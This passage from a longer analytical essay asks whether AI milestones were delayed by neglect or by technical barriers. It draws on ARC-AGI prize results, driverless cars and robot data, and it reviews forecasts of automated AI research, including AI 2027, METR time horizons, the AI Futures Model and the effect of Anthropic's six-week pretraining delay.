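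Davidson recognised the opposite danger for AGI, that the framework's predictions for the next few years were too high because AI systems at the time were still so far from the goal. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simple model's.

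The two agree because Davidson's sequential models don't use information about which steps researchers have completed. Suppose a milestone requires four steps that take ten years each on average. A forecaster who knows that three are complete should expect to wait ten years, while one who knows only that the milestone is unreached has to allow for the possibility that all four remain. For Go in 2014, the handicap record provided that kind of information.

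## What happened when investment arrived: ARC puzzles, driverless cars and robots

The most direct way to test the neglect explanation is to add money and people to a task and see whether progress speeds up. Investors and prize sponsors have done this for a set of visual puzzles, for driverless cars and for robots.

### The ARC puzzles and their prizes

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can practise for a particular one. People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private test puzzles.

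The ARC puzzles were very hard for programs. In 2020, a contest with $20,000 in prizes drew 913 teams. The winner solved 20 percent of the puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, and no neural network scored above 1 percent. Two more contests followed, each with $100,000 in prizes, but by early 2024 the record was only 33 percent. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop then founded the ARC Prize, which offered over $1 million in 2024, including $600,000 for the first team to reach 85 percent. In 2025, they replaced the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with a harder set.

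| Year | Test | Prizes on offer | Teams | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | $20,000 | 913 | 20% |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | $100,000 | – | 33% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | over $1 million | 1,430 | 55.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | $1 million | 1,455 | 24% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | $700,000 | 8,466, including a second contest | 91% |

The 2024 result suggests that ARC had been neglected. The record rose by 22.5 percentage points in a five-month contest, after rising by only 13 points in the previous four years. Chollet and colleagues also found that pooling all the 2020 entries would have given a score of 49 percent, far above what any single team had reached by early 2024. The methods needed to score 49 percent therefore existed in 2020, but no team had combined them.

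However, the most successful technique of 2024, test-time training, was older than the prize. A team using it trains a language model a little further on the examples in each new puzzle before the model answers. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were already doing this in 2023, and their team held both the 33 percent record and the 55.5 percent one. The technique also needs a pretrained language model, which companies had built for other purposes. The prize seems to have spread and refined an existing idea, at low cost because nobody claimed the $600,000.

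More computing power made little difference at this stage. A second leaderboard let entrants use commercial models and about 1,000 times the computing power allowed in the main contest, up to $10,000 per entry compared with about $10. Its best score was 53.6 percent, slightly below the record in the main contest.

### What o3 changed

Between 2020 and 2024, companies spent billions of dollars on ever larger language models. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0 percent and its GPT-4o scored 5 percent. In December 2024, OpenAI's new o3 model scored 75.7 percent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 reached 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much computing, which cost roughly $4,560 per puzzle.

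o3 was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the details. Chollet thought it was searching through possible chains of steps, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves, and argued that scale could not explain the result: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." The five points gained in four years of scaling support this. Computing power did matter once the new method existed, because the 172-fold increase added about 12 points.

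OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, which may have raised its score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not train the version it released to customers in April 2025 directly on the puzzles, and gave it less computing power. That version still scored 53 percent, more than ten times GPT-4o's score. The earlier version's 23-point lead could come from the ARC training, the extra computing or other differences between the two, but most of the jump from GPT-4o seems to have come from the general method.

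So language models did face a technical barrier, and OpenAI removed it while working on reasoning in general. But other programs were getting past it without OpenAI's method. When o3's results came out, a large pool of contest entries that were cheap to run could already score a combined 81 percent on the private puzzles.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes something close to a swap test. Researchers at the technology company built a small neural network with 75 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained it from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles. Training it and generating the answers took just over four hours on one graphics processor. The run would take less than four days on a chip twenty times slower, so a laboratory in 2019 could probably have afforded it.

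ARC-AGI-1 programs therefore lacked a good design rather than computing power, at least among specialised systems. Cognizant's researchers came across a good one while trying to build a guide for an evolutionary search. If more researchers had been working on the problem, someone would probably have found it sooner. The ARC-AGI-1 score somewhat overstates how good the design is, because the researchers could study the public puzzles, and the same approach solved only about 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

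### Why the later versions fell faster

Each new version of the ARC test was hard for the best models when it came out, but the time until a model scored above 85 percent kept getting shorter.

| Version | Released | Early score | First passed 85% | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | December 2024 | about five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (spring 2025) | by June 2026 | at most 15 months |
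| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% (March 2026) | September 2026, on an adapted setup | about half a year |

A common barrier that reasoning models removed would produce this pattern, but so could the growth in spending on AI over the same years.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids but requires more steps of reasoning. The released version of o3 scored 2.9 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2 percent in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent in November.

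In 2025 the best contest entry scored 24 percent, while the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6 percent by that December. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, thought that reaching the target accuracy was now mostly an engineering problem, but that reaching it efficiently still required new ideas. Less than a year later, four teams passed 85 percent within the contest's computing limits. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent. Either researchers had found the new ideas within months, or engineering had been enough to reach the target efficiently too.

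The prize was no larger in 2026 than in 2025, so its size can't explain the rise from 24 to 91 percent. There were more teams, and the models they could download for free were better. ARC Prize describes an ARC-AGI-3 entry that won a prize in 2026 and was built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The entry got its best score with all of the author's additions switched off.

The big laboratories may also have trained their models for the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that they had a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trained it on the correct ones, perhaps millions of them. As evidence, it cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty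 of relentless AI optimization* also emphasises that laboratories optimise for the test.

If this is what happened, ARC-AGI-2 partly fits the neglect explanation, since models beat it once rich companies worked on it. By 2025, four of these companies were reporting ARC scores when they released models. But the training loop only works if the model can already solve some of the puzzles it invents, so the same money would have bought much less progress in 2022, before reasoning models existed.

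### A low score with several causes

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the program needs a, the program's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A program that needs five times as many actions as a person gets 4 percent, and one that needs 1.2 times as many gets 69 percent. A steady improvement in efficiency can therefore look like a sudden leap.

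This effect is probably smaller than the formula suggests. ARC Prize observed in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

The test setup explains some of the low early scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and, in longer games, also dropped the oldest moves, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of dropping the oldest moves. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent without further training, and the model produced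 only a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize now reports results on both setups. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 81.2 percent in Faisal's report and 79 percent in earlier ones. Every leading model had scored below 1 percent in March, so the models themselves must also have improved greatly.

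Lack of investment is a poor explanation for the low scores in March. Researchers had added hand-built software to Claude Opus 4.6, which then scored 97.1 percent on a game they had prepared for but 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. More programmers doing the same kind of work would not have solved the private games. The $2 million in prizes did not produce the first high scores either. Commercial models had passed 95 percent on the adapted setup before the best contest entry of 2026 reached 72.56 percent.

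The prizes drew attention to the test and produced much cheaper solutions, but commercial models were the first to pass 85 percent on all three versions. General investment had little effect on the scores until reasoning models appeared, but a large effect afterwards. The training method behind reasoning models therefore looks like the main cause of when scores rose, with general investment paying for the strong models it needed.

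### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have attracted far more money than ARC, and for much longer. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered less than eight. The agency doubled the prize, and in 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. Such quick success once prizes were on offer suggests that nobody had seriously tried the available methods before.

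Ordinary roads took much longer. Google started its driverless car project in 2009, and its co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of the project, opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none in 2020.

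A lack of money can't explain these delays. General Motors spent over $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise before it stopped developing robotaxis in December 2024. By then Waymo had raised over $11 billion.

Waymo has since expanded its robotaxi service to 14 cities, adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, or roughly 357,000 a week. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles, so being able to drive without a human does not guarantee a profitable taxi service.

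Years of well-funded failure to build a driverless taxi are weaker evidence of a technical barrier than such failure would normally be, because a taxi has to meet a much stricter standard than a game program. AlphaGo reached its milestone despite losing one of its five games against Lee Sedol, but a car that failed on one trip in five would be useless, and even one failure in ten thousand trips would be dangerous.

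A strict standard can cause a long lag even if progress is steady. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles, and engineers halve the rate each year. The car can already give impressive demonstrations, but it will take ten years to reach one mistake per million miles. In this invented example, the engineers need no new ideas, and extra staff would shorten the wait.

Proving that a car is safe takes time as well. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a fleet has the same death rate, the chance of no deaths in m million miles is

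exp(−0.012 m).

Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of driving about 250 million miles without a death, so a company would need that many miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 11 years to drive that far. A thousand would take just over one year, but few cities would welcome that many unproven cars. Companies can learn faster from minor crashes, which are much more common, though these don't measure the risk of death directly.

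Waymo expanded gradually, from one area in 2020 to 14 cities in 2026. A strict standard explains this better than a single missing idea, which should have produced a long wait and then a jump. A technical barrier may still have contributed to the delay, because companies changed their methods during those years, especially by giving neural networks a larger role, and the current service may depend on those changes. Engineers also have few real examples of rare events to train the cars on, since a car may drive for months without meeting a child on a motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

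The choice of milestone matters more here than it did for Go. Counting from 2009, Google's project took 11 years to offer the public driverless rides. After 17 years, it still had not reached most American cities.

### Robots

A housework robot needs a capable body, a program to control it, and enough examples for the program to learn from. Researchers can test the body separately by having a person control it. In 2008, a Stanford University team filmed its prototype robot, PR1, tidying a living room under a person's remote control. Robot bodies were therefore good enough for some slow, simple housework long before any program could do it unaided. This gap is called a hardware overhang. Sewing or nursing may be different, because fine touch is much harder to build.

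Data is a more plausible limit. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but no such archive existed for robot movements. In 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence trained a general-purpose robot model on about 10,000 hours of recordings. A year later another start-up, Generalist, reported having 270,000 hours, so companies with funding can expand this kind of data quickly.

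Collecting as much training data for robots as language models had might cost a great deal. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At 150 words a minute, a person would need roughly 1.2 billion hours to say that much, over 4,000 times Generalist's total. Paying operators $30 an hour to record robots for that long would cost nearly $40 billion. The humanoid robot company Figure raised over $1 billion in 2025, a huge sum for robotics but a small fraction of that cost.

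This comparison is very crude, since an hour of movement and an hour of speech don't contain the same amount of useful information. Robots might also learn from ordinary videos of people, or from simulations, and then need far fewer recordings. How well that works depends partly on better ideas, so the data shortage could be either a lack of money or a technical barrier. Money was the main limit if robots keep improving steadily as companies buy more recordings, but not if the gains fade while the robots still make basic mistakes.

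Even if robots improved steadily, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to spending on robots alone. Robot companies increasingly start from vision and language models built by others, so their robots can improve because those models got better.

### Money for a task and money for its prerequisites

Some funding pays people to work directly on a task, as the ARC contests and the Ing Foundation's Go prizes did. Other spending can supply a prerequisite for a task that nobody had in mind. OpenAI developed reasoning models for general use, and they turned out to solve ARC puzzles. Image recognition research similarly supplied a prerequisite for Go.

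Counting only the money spent on ARC, like counting only the effort spent on Go, would therefore have left out the research behind the largest jump. But a forecaster who counted all spending on language models would have seen scores rise by five percentage points after billions of dollars of investment, and might have expected the barrier to last for decades.

The record should include both kinds of spending but list them separately, because the signs in the table are easier to interpret when readers know which kind had changed.

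| Sign | Favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rises greatly but results barely move | Barrier | Language models on ARC-AGI-1, 2020–2024 |
| One new method soon works on several related tasks | Barrier | Reasoning models on all three ARC tests |
| Existing methods would have done much better if somebody had combined them | Neglect | The pooled ARC entries of 2020 |
| Results improve quickly once a prize attracts serious teams | Neglect | Desert driving, 2004–2005 |
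| A well-funded company arrives and makes a large jump | Both | AlphaGo in 2015–2016 |
| Progress is steady but slow despite heavy funding | Both, or a strict standard | Driverless taxis |

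## Forecasts of the gaps that remain

Many AI forecasters now focus on AI research itself, because systems that could do this research might speed up progress on everything else. Effort is harder to treat as a separate input here than it was in Go, because reaching one milestone adds to the effort available for the next. AI companies use each new model to help build its successor, whereas weak Go programs did not help anyone write stronger ones.

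### AI 2027 and its list of gaps

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The main milestone in its timeline forecast was the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company's programming staff would be if it had 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast.

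One of the project's methods for dating this milestone was called benchmarks and gaps:

1. Extrapolate scores on a benchmark of AI research engineering tasks to the date when AI systems have mastered it.
2. List what a real programmer does that the benchmark doesn't test, such as handling a very large codebase or working without ready-made feedback.
3. For each of these gaps, estimate how long today's human researchers would take to close it without help from AI.
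4. Add up the times, then shorten the total to allow for the help that AI systems will give along the way.

For example, if AI systems master the benchmark in January 2026 and the remaining gaps would take human researchers 12, 6 and 6 months to close, the milestone arrives 24 months later, in January 2028. If AI also makes research 1.5 times as fast on average, the 24 months shrink to 16 and the milestone arrives in May 2027. The project repeated the last two steps for the milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence.

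This method holds human effort constant and represents a technical barrier only as a chance that a gap takes very long. The more gaps there are, the more likely it is that at least one will. Suppose each of six gaps has an 80 percent chance of taking six months and a 20 percent chance of taking ten years. The six medians total three years, but there is a 74 percent chance that at least one gap takes ten. A forecaster therefore has to simulate the whole range for every gap, as the AI Futures Project did, and the result depends heavily on how likely a barrier seems at each one. The list can also leave out a gap that nobody has noticed. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expected the model to contain mistakes, so he put the superhuman coder in 2030, later than the model's estimate of December 2028.

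### Time horizons

The project's other method extrapolated time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR records how long skilled people take to finish each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, it fits a logistic curve to each model's success rates. One way to write the curve is

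P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The time horizon, h, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, put the time horizon of the model behind the original ChatGPT at about 30 seconds. GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR has since added longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also reported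 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A time horizon of 27 hours would have to double 6.2 times to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. That would take 22 months if each doubling took 3.6 months, and nearly three years if each took 5.5 months, as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project assumed in late 2025. Nobody knows whether a working year is the right target, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers.

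### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the project replaced its earlier models with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). These are the model's main milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
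| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice their own lead over the median professional |

In the model, people, AI systems and computing power for experiments together produce better software. The model multiplies the software's efficiency by the computing power used for training to get "effective compute". As effective compute grows, AI systems get better at coding and at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Better coding and taste then speed up the next round of software research. The forecasters use time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, and they assume that growth in staff and computing power slows over time.

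With median settings, AI 2027's time-horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons double at an ever faster rate, or in September 2028 if they double at a constant rate. The new model gave December 2031, about five years later than the first date and three and a quarter years later than the second. The project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
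|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| A company's staff and computing power grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other quantities, mainly the growth of time horizons | 1 year |

About four of the five years thus come from assumptions about research inputs and how much progress they produce. Slower measured progress accounts for only 0.6 years. In the old model, if AI doubled research productivity and kept it there, software would improve twice as fast forever. The new model includes diminishing returns to research effort. The old model also overestimated how much early AI systems would help, partly because of a programming error.

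### A year of updates

The project's forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's new median for the Automated Coder as mid-2028, down from late 2029. He now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months, and that a one-year horizon at 80 percent reliability would be enough, rather than the three years he had required before. At a steady four months per doubling, that lower requirement makes the forecast about six months earlier.

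In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, has to reach U, and the excess over 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

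Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and D at five months. This gives 4.25 doublings over 21 months, with the Automated Coder arriving in May 2028. But based on a METR study, he considered 1.04 a rough lower bound for current uplift, and starting from that value moves the arrival to spring 2030. The forecasters' medians, which combined this method with others, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also gave a 10 percent chance that the milestone would come after October 2070, which allows for a barrier nobody has identified.

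The latest update came on 10 November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the estimated chance of this happening by November was below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

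All the forecasters behind the update now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher between July and September 2027, while extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The forecasters also reran the AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and got a median of February 2027. This result deserves less trust because it relies on the few runs that matched an unexpected speedup. If the model failed to predict the speedup because something in it is wrong, those runs may be wrong too.

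METR's finding is evidence against the assumption that contributed most to the five-year shift, which was that AI would help little before it could fully automate coding. According to the project's own comparison, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the public version. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have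 started it but could not explain why it lasted.

### How recent forecasts fared

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

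| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

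Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but even he did not expect a score of 97 percent until 2030. He gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often assumed a rate halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. Second, he treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as a small step, when on an exponential trend it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

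Forecasts about new mathematics failed by much more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its models' solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of this by the end of 2027, partly because he suspected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. He had in effect predicted a technical barrier that turned out to be weak or absent.

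Todd's tally probably makes forecasters look somewhat more cautious than they were, because by October a forecast for December 2026 can already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. Some cautious forecasts were also right. Todd and most others had expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and the August update put it at 70 to 90 percent.

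A forecast can identify the main barrier correctly and still get the date wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would take and when companies could afford it. Her median was about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with correctly predicting that more computing power would drive progress, but considers the date about twenty years too late. A successor model by Tom Davidson used the same approach and gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than it assumed, and with updated figures it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Both models assumed that investment and research would grow more slowly than they did.

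### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Earlier in 2026, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in a 13 November essay, quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, Patel wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months". Patel also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change in Patel's forecast.

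Ege Erdil, who worked on the estimates of returns to research effort described earlier, expects a longer wait. In a Dwarkesh Podcast debate on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are forecasts for slightly different milestones, because a system could match every expert some years before companies had automated all work. But that difference alone seems too small to explain a ten-year gap.

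Other forecasters fall between them or have moved towards Patel's view. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Paul Christiano once argued from the history of Go that AI would mostly improve gradually, but now thinks very rapid progress is likely very soon.

If AI research faces the same barriers that held back AI in mathematics, and the new methods have removed them, progress in mathematics is strong evidence for Patel's view. If AI research also has barriers of its own, they may remain after AI succeeds in mathematics, just as no-limit poker still had barriers to overcome after AI succeeded at limit poker.

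### Checkable answers

A computer can often check whether a mathematical proof is correct, so companies can train a model by having it attempt millions of problems and rewarding the correct answers. Training a model this way to choose research topics is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good.

A correct scientific idea can take a long time to be rewarded. In *Terence Tao*, a conversation with the mathematician, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. His circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older system, so training that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured the wrong theory.

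METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the barrier may slow progress rather than stop it.

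Ordinary research also looks harder for AI than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the success rates of agents working alone on the company's own research tasks.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough fit of METR's curve to these four figures gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The March figure is especially uncertain because it lies outside the range of the data. The October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, and the doubling time is about five months instead of 3.6. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that real work is far messier than benchmarks and that forecasts based on METR's chart are becoming less accurate every month. He finds that OpenAI's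 internal time horizon at 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

Naam's evidence weakens the case for 2027 more than the case for rapid progress in general. Even at five months per doubling, the length of tasks that agents can do would grow about fivefold a year. Success rates also range from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. This range looks more like the result of several separate weaknesses than of one barrier that holds back everything.

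### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which requires chips. A company with ten times as many researchers but no more chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. If research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the output. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing, the extra researchers add nothing once the chips are fully in use.

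This shortage does not seem to have stopped the recent acceleration. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times. Surveyed OpenAI researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power for three months to keep their coding agents, which suggests that computing power was not the only thing limiting their work.

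Labour doesn't seem to be the only limit either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model considered themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive. If they were right, a twelvefold increase in labour would be making the company's overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast. METR gave these informal polls very little weight, so the comparison can't show how much other factors limit progress.

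### Research judgement

Researchers who choose better experiments learn more from each one, so they can make progress despite a shortage of chips. The AI Futures Model therefore depends heavily on how fast AI systems acquire this judgement, called research taste. Its forecasters estimated that speed from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. AI Impacts collected the same kind of evidence for chess and Go.

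Progress after full automation depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, any number of doublings takes less than 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years, in total. This ratio was about 0.7 with AI 2027's settings. In the median case of the newer model, research taste alone gives a ratio of 1.2, so each doubling takes longer than the last and any explosion needs more chips or other help. The ratio was below 1 in 38 percent of the simulations.

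Models did poorly on the best direct test of research judgement so far. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77 percent of the time. With 92 pairs, the standard error of the model's score is about 5 percentage points, so its lead over chance is just under two standard errors. This is weak evidence of any skill, particularly since it was the best of several models. There is stronger evidence that the model does worse than humans.

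In November Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Newer models are generally much better at coding and mathematics, so research judgement does not seem to improve automatically with other abilities. A separate technical barrier would produce this result, but neglect might too, because companies have had an easy way to train models on mathematics and may have put little work into training judgement.

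TASTE is also in tension with the November forecasts. In the typical simulation that matched METR's estimate of the acceleration, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Both results could be right, because judging written safety proposals is a different skill from picking experiments that will make a model stronger, and experiments give quicker feedback. But TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents also struggle with research judgement and experiment planning.

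### What a six-week delay does

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported the AI Futures Project's model-based estimate that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

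The estimate is so small mainly because it assumes Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks and use what they find when the training run starts, so the AI model comes out later but should be better. The delay also happens only once. Lifland thought the modeled effect of the delay was slightly too small.

Repeated delays in using new AI models for research have a much larger effect in the same modelling, because each one interrupts the loop in which better AI speeds up research.

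| Measure | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

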